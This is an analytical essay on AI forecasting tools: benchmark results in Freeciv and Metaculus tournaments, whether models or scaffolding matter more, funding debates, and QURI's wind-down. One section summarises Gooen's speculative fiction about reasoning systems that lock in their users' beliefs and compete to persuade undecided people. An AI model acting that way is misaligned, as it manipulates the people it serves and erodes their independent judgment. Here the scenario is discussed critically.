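As with the timetables, the city will try only one option, so the outcome can't show whether a causal forecast about its buses was right. Researchers can test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight, by saving a game, changing one thing and playing on from both versions. Gooen suggested this sort of artificial situation to danspoko.

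Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. In some games, they had switched a civilisation's government to a republic or given it 500 gold. All nine models forecast these altered games better, on average, when told of the change. But in one trial with Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score rose from 0.169 without a condition to 0.360 when the switch to a republic was given as a condition, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Adding a meaningless condition gave a score of 0.165, so the switch itself caused the worse score, not the conditional wording. Lee and colleagues call these trials demonstrations, not a full test.

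Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested eleven models across 475 game worlds. They measured how well each model predicted the size of a change's effect:

Capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the actual effects).

If a change adds two cities and the model predicts five, the score is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. Predicting no effect at all scores 0. In the main set of games, all eleven models scored below zero, from −0.65 to −0.08. Most predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but they tended to shift their forecasts too much, and by about as much for placebo changes as for real ones. An expert system that combined one of the models with a game manual and other tools scored 0.13, so a positive score was possible.

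Li and colleagues also ran a contest similar to danspoko's, but with only AI contestants. An AI player revised its plans either alone or with advice from one of four models, and the researchers played out each version several times. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the game score by 1.40 and 1.28 points compared with revising alone. Advice from Kimi K3, the best of the four at ordinary forecasting, lowered it by 0.66. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, and in a separate, longer trial, Kimi's help was better than no help.

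The individual cases are more informative. In one, the player had mistaken a conditional probability of losing for a certainty. Claude Opus 5 corrected this and had the player spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended raising taxes and cutting research to pay for defences against an attack that never came. Both decisions depended on what an opponent would do and what a precaution would cost, neither of which can be worked out by extending a trend. Freeciv's computer opponents follow fixed rules, so human rivals who adapt would probably be harder to predict.

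### Who acts on the forecasts?

Investors report the most dramatic results. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder whose system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another company that was beating the stock market by 25%. Both figures come from the founders themselves. The first founder didn't expect to repeat his result, because his system had already made the easiest profits. Profits on a prediction market come from other traders' losses, so they are evidence of accuracy but not of better decisions for anyone else.

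Evidence from other businesses and from governments is much thinner. Google DeepMind has used superforecasters to predict risks from one of its models, but they were human. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, tested ChatGPT's live forecasts of US inflation and found them largely inaccurate and stale. The paper tested a general chatbot, not a central bank's use of a specialised system.

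Better accuracy alone may not improve decisions. *Request for Proposals*, from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes that a record of accuracy often fails to convince decision-makers, and recommends giving them the reasoning too. The forecast also has to bear on something they can do. For example, a rise in a candidate's chance of winning from 45% to 60% might not help most organisations decide how to act.

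People sometimes dismiss a forecast because they dislike the answer. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, a cause on which the author's own movement was spending heavily. He decided that the question was probably outside the range in which such systems are reliable, and admitted that this was "a bad look". His reason may be sound, since the systems have little record on unprecedented treaties, but people could find a similar excuse to ignore forecasts about almost any important decision.

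Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that much of the value of a scenario exercise comes from bringing experts and decision-makers together to think, which doesn't happen when they are simply given a number. He cites research by superforecasting pioneer Philip Tetlock and two colleagues, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A council that buys its bus forecast for $8 misses a discussion that might have brought councillors closer together.

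### Would developers know when to stop?

Gooen's main safeguard against harm is benefit claim 3, that people who build forecasting tools should use them to judge whether further improvements would do good, and stop if the expected value turns negative. This could cap the harm, but only if the tools can predict long-run effects, the developers are willing to stop, and nobody else carries on.

The tools are weakest at forecasting long-run effects. In Lee and colleagues' Freeciv games, the error in numerical forecasts was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns ahead as at 30. On yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score at 210 turns was 0.264, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. In a companion study, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), models estimated the level that a civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries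 fell below that level. A developer relying on such forecasts would miss many of the bad outcomes that ought to make them stop.

A forecaster's good track record may not be a reliable guide either. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic or other catastrophe. Until one happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the forecaster who says 0% would probably still have the better record at the end of them.

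Developers of tools that might speed up AI would also have to forecast AI progress, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. Alexander's example is from summer 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. He describes such underestimates every year, which suggests they aren't just bad luck. Even the AI Futures Project, whose members specialise in forecasting AI, found that coding agents had improved faster over a few months than they expected.

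Specialists have done better than this suggests on some questions. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of AI predictions. The technical predictions mostly held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo thinks those three areas increasingly determine how AI will turn out. This limits what forecasting can do for AI safety, even though people in that field are unusually willing to act on forecasts.

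The other two conditions are no easier to meet. A developer who stops may lose income or funding, and so has a strong reason to find fault with the forecast. And if ten developers each had a 90% chance of recognising that the next step was harmful, and judged independently, all ten would stop only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If they shared one forecasting tool, they would agree more often, but they would also make the same mistakes. Claim 3 describes a sensible habit for a responsible developer, and it may catch harms that appear quickly, but it doesn't cap the total harm.

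### Could the tools speed up AI?

Gooen's crux about AI developers describes a case where claim 3 would be badly needed. AI companies might be much better than everyone else at building forecasting tools into their work, but the tools might not help them make AI safe or persuade them to try. The companies would then build more powerful systems faster without becoming more careful, which Gooen says could be really bad.

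Gooen thinks better forecasting tools are unlikely to do harm by helping AI companies. The companies would have to become smarter about making AI without becoming much smarter about making it safe, although safety is in their own interest. The groups that could block them, including other companies and people who don't want AI to go poorly, would also have to fail to benefit enough from the same tools.

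Forecasting tools could improve faster at predicting the results of training runs than at predicting whether safety measures will work, even if no one intends this. A company can find out within days whether a forecast about a training run was right and use the result to improve its forecaster, but it may wait years to learn whether a safety measure would hold in a much more capable system. A company might also believe a forecast of danger and continue anyway because its rivals would. Gooen's argument from self-interest is weakest in this situation, which is the prisoner's dilemma of claim 2.

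Coefficient Giving considered the same risk before inviting proposals for forecasting tools and concluded that the net effect was more likely to be positive. Its funding was modest, it focused on using models rather than fundamentally improving them, and it expected the tools to make models more transparent and better calibrated. It also defined the scope to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities. Those are good reasons to think that one set of grants would add little to AI progress. They apply less to companies with far larger budgets, and Gooen sees no clear line between AI forecasting technology and general improvements in LLMs.

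### Control, exploitation and complexity

Gooen expects governments such as China's and North Korea's to use better forecasting to control their populations, but guesses that benefits elsewhere, including better western governments, will outweigh the damage. He sees no reason to predict a dramatic change in the balance of power. His guess is about the world as a whole, though, and if the police can forecast who will organise a protest, better government abroad does not help the organiser. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who warns that the surest way to predict where people will be is to make them be there.

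Companies could exploit customers in a similar way if they could predict customers' behaviour better than the customers themselves could. A gym that could predict which new members would stop coming by March could offer annual contracts to just those people. Gooen wants governments to act against such practices and wants access to forecasting to be spread fairly. Cheap forecasts would help spread access, but the gym would still have attendance records that the customer lacks.

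His third worry is that smarter people and systems make civilisation more complex, and that the harms of complexity may eventually exceed the benefits. He answers that such a disaster would be predictable, so people could judge each step as they came to it, and that forecasting also makes many things simpler. That answer works if whoever takes the step also bears the harm it causes. Suppose each of 100 firms can add a financial product that earns it $1 million but costs all 100 firms $20,000 each in added risk. Each firm correctly forecasts that adding its product will gain it $980,000, so all of them do it. Each then earns $1 million but loses $2 million to the added risk. Better forecasts would reveal the problem, but preventing it would take a rule or an agreement.

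### Lock-in and misplaced trust

The 2024 essay barely covers systems that mislead their own users. Gooen wrote about them in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labelled speculative fiction and posted in March 2025. It is set in 2028 and assumes that humanity has broadly succeeded in aligning AI. People on the American right use a reasoning system called DR-MAGA, people on the far left use DR-JUSTICE, and managers buy polished versions from consulting firms. The most accurate system is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, so few people outside hedge funds and technical academia use it.

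At first the accurate system wins bets against the others. Its advantage then shrinks, and rival systems become better at keeping their users' beliefs fixed. They compete hardest for people who have not yet chosen a side, because they are the easiest to persuade. Eventually most people with resources have committed to one system and let it act for them, and their views stop changing.

The story undermines the hope, behind benefit claim 1, that people will recognise the better forecaster and listen to it. In the story, everyone could check which system is most accurate, but few care. The extreme ending depends on AI being extremely persuasive, and Gooen offers no evidence that it would be. The earlier stages require only that people choose a system they like over a more accurate one.

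People can also trust a system too much even when no one is trying to manipulate them. Alam and colleagues found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts looked comparable to established benchmarks when prompts told it to forecast as if from an earlier date. Its live forecasts were inaccurate, so an official who had seen only the first result would have trusted it too much. The placebo result of Li and colleagues suggests a similar danger for anyone comparing options. A councillor who asked such a model about a trivial change, such as a new colour for the buses, might be told to expect a real effect on ridership.

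In *Position*, a 2026 paper, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that heavy reliance on AI also erodes people's skills and leaves them vulnerable when the systems are unavailable. They did not test this in an experiment, but their argument suggests a precaution for forecasting. Councillors could write down their own estimate before they see the machine's, which would keep them in practice and give them a record to help them judge when to overrule it.

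## Does the model or the software matter more, and what is worth funding?

Most of Gooen's thirteen components need scaffolding, the software around the model. He first claims that ambitious systems will need a lot of it, including databases, web applications and programs that process thousands of questions in one run. His second claim is that heavy scaffolding makes a system hard to study. Unlike a saved model, a large system is expensive to deploy and changes often, and its earlier versions may no longer be available. Two systems may also differ so much in structure that a finding about one doesn't apply to the other.

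Claim 3 is that scaffolding favours centralised systems, because startups or companies' in-house teams usually end up handling complex web projects. People may use only one or two such systems and never notice a smaller one that does a few things unusually well. Claim 4 is that scaffolding costs more than forecasting competitions pay. Gooen did not expect people to build great scaffolding on their own to win less than $50,000, when they would also have to maintain it, design an interface and perhaps handle billing. Claim 5 is that new frameworks or startups could make this work much easier, though early projects might turn out to have used the wrong framework.

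These claims lead to Gooen's crux about where progress will come from, which he illustrates with text editing. In 2024, an LLM asked to change 50 words in a 10,000-word report would usually generate the whole report again. Scaffolding can instead prompt the model for a list of changes, perhaps 150 words long, and apply them with ordinary code. But the AI company can also build faster editing into the system that runs the model, which makes the outside tool unnecessary. Gooen thought the same could happen with long-term planning. If most improvements come this way, a few leading developers will decide which functions exist and leave little for anyone else to build.

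### Models first, then software

Metaculus (2026) collected eleven of its analyses of AI forecasting, run between October 2024 and May 2026. In the first four quarters of its bot tournaments, the choice of model mattered most. Simple bots with a leading model finished in the top five, and better prompts could not raise a weaker model to the same level. Differences in scaffolding started to show only by fall 2025, when 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey were using a leading model.

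That season, the five best scaffolded bots beat their plain baselines by 5 to 11 points per question on the peer score, which compares a forecaster's accuracy with that of the other entrants. The leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the software was worth:

5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6 months to 11 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 12 months of model progress.

Metaculus rounds this to nine months. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the five bots were chosen for the comparison because they finished at the top, which takes some luck. In November 2026, Alexander put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised forecasters, and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. Six months is at the low end of the Metaculus range, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at it, so it is weak evidence that the gap has narrowed.

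Builders can keep a six-month lead for years by putting each new model into their existing software. The lead is valuable to a trader but less so to a charity, since anyone willing to wait six months would get the same accuracy from an ordinary chatbot.

Metaculus's house bots, which use little software around the model, fell in the rankings between mid-2025 and spring 2026. If models were taking over the software's functions, these plain bots should have been catching up with elaborate ones. Part of the fall probably came from rivals switching to better models, so it doesn't prove that the software became more valuable, but it also doesn't suggest that the software was becoming useless.

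The fall 2025 survey gives some idea of what the useful software does. "Winners" here are bots that won prize money.

| Practice | Groups compared | Stronger group | Weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research sources used | Winners and non-winners | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| LLM calls per question | Winners and non-winners | about 28 | 7 |
| Looks up similar resolved questions | Winners and non-winners | 34% | 0% |
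| Calculates base rates explicitly | Top 15 and bottom half of winners | 40% | 7% |
| Limits extreme forecasts | Top 15 and bottom half of winners | 47% | 29% |

These are correlations from one season, and the survey covered so many practices that one or two could be flukes. Limiting extreme forecasts has the clearest rationale. Under logarithmic scoring, a bot that raises its forecast from 97% to 99.9% gains about 3 points if the event happens and loses about 340 if it doesn't. This improves the expected score only if the bot is wrong less than about once in 116 such forecasts. Bots are often less reliable than that, because they misread units or treat an open question as settled. One leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units bug.

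An AI company could build any of these practices into a chatbot. But cheaper models make more scaffolding affordable. In notes from about early 2025, Gooen imagined models a thousand times faster and cheaper. He thought a system might then make a hundred parallel calls to answer one question, with other software comparing the answers and resolving contradictions.

Tournament scores also cover only a few of his components. They don't measure how well a system surveys residents about a bus line, or whether councillors understand its chart. Somebody still has to connect a better model to the residents and councillors. The answer to the crux therefore depends on the part of the system. AI companies may well take over the forecasting step, but they have less reason to build the connections that one city council needs.

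### Who builds it?

The prizes are as small as Gooen expected. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a tournament every four months in which entrants split $50,000, and a $1,000 contest every two weeks. Prizes total $175,000 a year.

Hobbyists entered anyway, and regularly finished in the top five. In the fall 2025 survey, development time barely correlated with score (r = 0.08). Some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build, and others took more than four months of full-time work. At $50 an hour, 40 hours would cost $2,000, which the prizes could cover, but four months would cost about $35,000, which they hardly could. Some effort did matter, since the bots that won nothing were mostly among those that took the least time to build, and everyone who reported at least 80 hours won some money.

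Sharing the software has also been easier than Gooen feared. Jan Flatley-Feldman's bot, the best open-source entry, came ninth in fall 2025, and anyone can copy and adapt it. It sends each question to several leading models, takes the median and adds a news search. Metaculus offers a simpler template that takes under an hour to set up.

Claim 4 was therefore too pessimistic about competitive forecasting bots, which only need to search, forecast and average. It holds up better for the ambitious systems Gooen had in mind, which also need billing, an interface and a store of knowledge that others can use. Companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen have built more than simple bots, and they sell products as well as compete for prizes. Their arrival supports the part of claim 3 about startups. It is less clear whether the market will shrink to one or two systems, but if ordinary chatbots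 do reach the same accuracy, their owners will have an advantage because they already have the users.

Claim 5 has partly come true through the models themselves. In the same early 2025 notes, Gooen estimated that even a simple web application with over 100,000 users could cost $1 million to $10 million a year to develop, and he expected LLMs to cut that cost sharply. Lower costs would also weaken claim 4, since small prizes and grants would pay for more software.

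### Stored or on-demand forecasts

Builders also have to decide how much work a system should do before anyone asks a question. A forecast made on demand can fit the user's exact situation, but it is harder to produce. Gooen expected early systems to save general forecasts and use an LLM for the "last mile" of finding the saved forecasts closest to a new question and adapting them to it.

Reusing a forecast could save a lot of money. Suppose a full forecast of the new bus line's ridership costs $8, and adapting it to one resident's street costs 10 cents. Making a full forecast for each of 500 residents would cost $4,000, while making one and adapting it for each resident would cost $58.

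Gooen recommends saving every forecast, especially expensive ones, while taking care with private information. A system that expects many questions on a topic could also collect data in advance. But he advises against perfecting a scorable function for conditions people are unlikely to ask about, such as a bus running every two minutes. A rough version is enough until someone asks, when the system can improve it and save the result.

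QURI had based its strategy on detailed numeric models prepared in advance, which people could score, work on together and reuse in later estimates. In a later comment, Gooen wrote that a year of rapid progress in LLMs had changed his view substantially. If an LLM can easily write a numeric model when someone needs it, there is little benefit in having one ready. He would now store insights that take a lot of work to find and are useful for many questions. For example, a note might list the two considerations that matter most when estimating OpenAI's revenue and name a Twitter account that is a surprisingly good source.

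In this case, models took over work that QURI had built software to do, which is the risk Gooen's crux describes. The stored insights are still useful because they contain information that a model can't easily produce on its own.

### Where could a nonprofit help?

Gooen's essay doesn't rank projects. It ends with five suggestions for further work:

- Build benchmarks for complete LEPs and use them to improve the systems.
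- Work out how philanthropists should choose between projects, perhaps with the help of forecasts.
- Estimate the cost-effectiveness of this work compared with other altruistic projects.
- Publish concrete ideas for enthusiasts, whose experiments might also reveal people worth employing full time.
- Turn the essay's claims and cruxes into questions for forecasting platforms and LLMs.

His most concrete request is for a simple web service that can search the internet and make forecasts, as the baseline for other systems. It would offer several versions that never change, and researchers would need to trust it to stay online. Keeping those versions available would probably require an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep running, because a company can withdraw a model it hosts.

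Gooen warns that the most likely failure is that nonprofit projects make no difference, either because models improve so fast that only the large AI companies can do useful work, or because businesses take the obvious opportunities. He also warns that researchers and funders might neglect the area because its terminology is too confused to describe it clearly. Few people understand "epistemics", judgmental forecasting is a niche subject, and "forecasting" alone could mean almost anything.

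Lukas Finnveden gave more specific advice two months later in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He wanted work that would still matter after a few years of AI progress, and one of his rules was "Avoid building stuff that others will build better." That rules out building better agents, because AI companies already have huge incentives to make them. He also relied on the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods using more computation tend to overtake methods with built-in human knowledge.

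This conflicts with Gooen's hope that effective altruists and rationalists, who have written a lot about how to break down hard problems, might be very well suited to turning those methods into automated workflows. Finnveden expected future forecasting systems to move freely between considerations without a fixed series of steps. The tournament evidence is mixed. Bots that calculated base rates explicitly did better, but in two rounds of prompt experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse. We can't tell from either result which methods will still help with much stronger models.

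Forethought lists several projects that meet Finnveden's standard. One is automatic question writing and resolution, which turns computing power into training data. Finnveden worried in 2024 that models were not quite good enough for this, but FutureSearch had built such a system by 2026. Another is "past-casting", which means testing a model on past events after training it only on data from before them. Developers who trained a model on data in date order could save versions with many different cutoff dates. They would have to commit to this before a large training run, so someone needs to show on smaller models that it does no harm. A third project is to test which kinds of argument lead people to the truth on questions that are hard to check.

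Finnveden also saw some value in work that models soon surpass, because the people who do it gain skills and a good demonstration might persuade AI companies and governments to invest. He wanted some of these efforts to start inside AI companies, in case outsiders could no longer compete.

Metaculus now thinks that putting forecasts into useful products is a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Its review of about 80 outside papers, blogs and benchmarks found no test of AI forecasters on an organisation's internal questions, such as whether a project will finish on time, using its internal documents. Models learn mainly from public data, so they could be notably worse at such questions. Of all these ideas, that test perhaps has the best case for outside funding, because organisations need to know how well AI forecasters do on internal questions before relying on them, and public tournaments can't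 show this.

### What QURI built

QURI's main attempt to combine LLMs with its earlier work was Squiggle AI, which uses an LLM to write models in the Squiggle language. In *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs*, Gooen (2024) argued that such models could represent far more than a narrow forecast, but that nobody had clear benchmarks for judging them. Gooen announced the tool in January 2025 and a month later launched a $300 competition for models.

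His next tool, RoastMyPost, appeared in December 2025 and uses LLMs to evaluate blog posts and other writing. It resembles one of nine project ideas he had circulated earlier, in which AI critics comment on a document's logical errors. Another of the nine was to test whether an AI forecaster's answers are consistent with one another. For example, if it gives the bus line a 21% chance of reaching its target and an 85% chance of missing it, we can tell before 2029 that at least one answer is wrong. In 2026 his main project was LongtermWiki, which Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen* page describes as a structured knowledge base of organisations, debates and track records in AI safety.

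### The funding dispute

Coefficient Giving, one of QURI's funders, had planned to spend about $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $1 million, and named Squiggle AI as an example of existing work on building forecasting models. It reasoned, much as Finnveden did, that AI companies would reduce obvious errors on their own because customers notice them, but might leave subtle biases that don't hurt sales.

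Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund stopped operating on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds. It gave no reason in either notice, so the closure could reflect either a change of priorities or a low opinion of the work.

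Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, welcomed the closure. Abramovitch (2026) estimated in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that effective altruist funders had put nearly $100 million into forecasting, including Squiggle. He called forecasting a solution in search of a problem. He argued that work on other causes had gotten hens out of cages or saved lives from malaria, but forecasting had no comparable list of better decisions. He thought forecasting survived because it was fun and had become part of the community's culture.

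In *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, who disclosed his interest, wrote that the institute had influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, but could not publish most of the details. He compared the institute to a think tank, whose effects are also spread out and hard to measure. He admitted that its impact had fallen far short of his hopes. He expected AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper.

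Confidential successes may be real, but donors can't compare them with the benefits of malaria nets. Abramovitch's argument also lumps together different investments, as a grantmaker at Founders Pledge pointed out in the comments. These include paying for a new platform, improving accuracy and helping an institution adopt forecasting. The grantmaker doubted the value of further precision, since no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one, but thought that making forecasts could improve how an institution reasons. Gooen's warning about terminology applies here, because people were arguing about whether to fund "forecasting" when they mainly disagreed about which kind to fund.

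Abramovitch's case is strongest against platforms, which several of his critics agreed had received too much money. It is weaker against AI tools that had existed for only a year or two. One commenter was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions at large institutions, which may provide better evidence. The cost-effectiveness estimates that Gooen called for in 2024 would have helped both sides.

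### QURI stops new work

On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced that QURI would maintain its main software but develop nothing new. He gave three reasons: tight computing budgets, growing concern that powerful AI would arrive soon, and an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, which he judged to have a higher expected value than continuing. QURI had enough committed money to keep Guesstimate, Squiggle and RoastMyPost running for at least four years, and he wrote that impactful researchers still used the first two.

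His move is poor evidence about the value of the tools. A founder can leave useful work for something better, and QURI had depended almost entirely on him for a year. The move fits his crux in one respect, since limited computing power is a much smaller problem inside a leading AI company. In the comments, he said that LLMs' growing abilities had made him less sure that Squiggle could support a large business.

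Funding had also been difficult. QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year, but Gooen wrote that most effective altruist funders now concentrated on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. Another of its past supporters, the Long-Term Future Fund, closed in 2026. EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which lists forecasting as a supporting area. The new fund started with about $1 million, and most grants were expected to be under $150,000. A grant of that size could pay for a baseline service or a small experiment, but not for several years of a software team. When one reader proposed taking over QURI and turning it into an incubator, Gooen advised studying the funding climate first, because it would be easy to create organisations that nobody would then fund.
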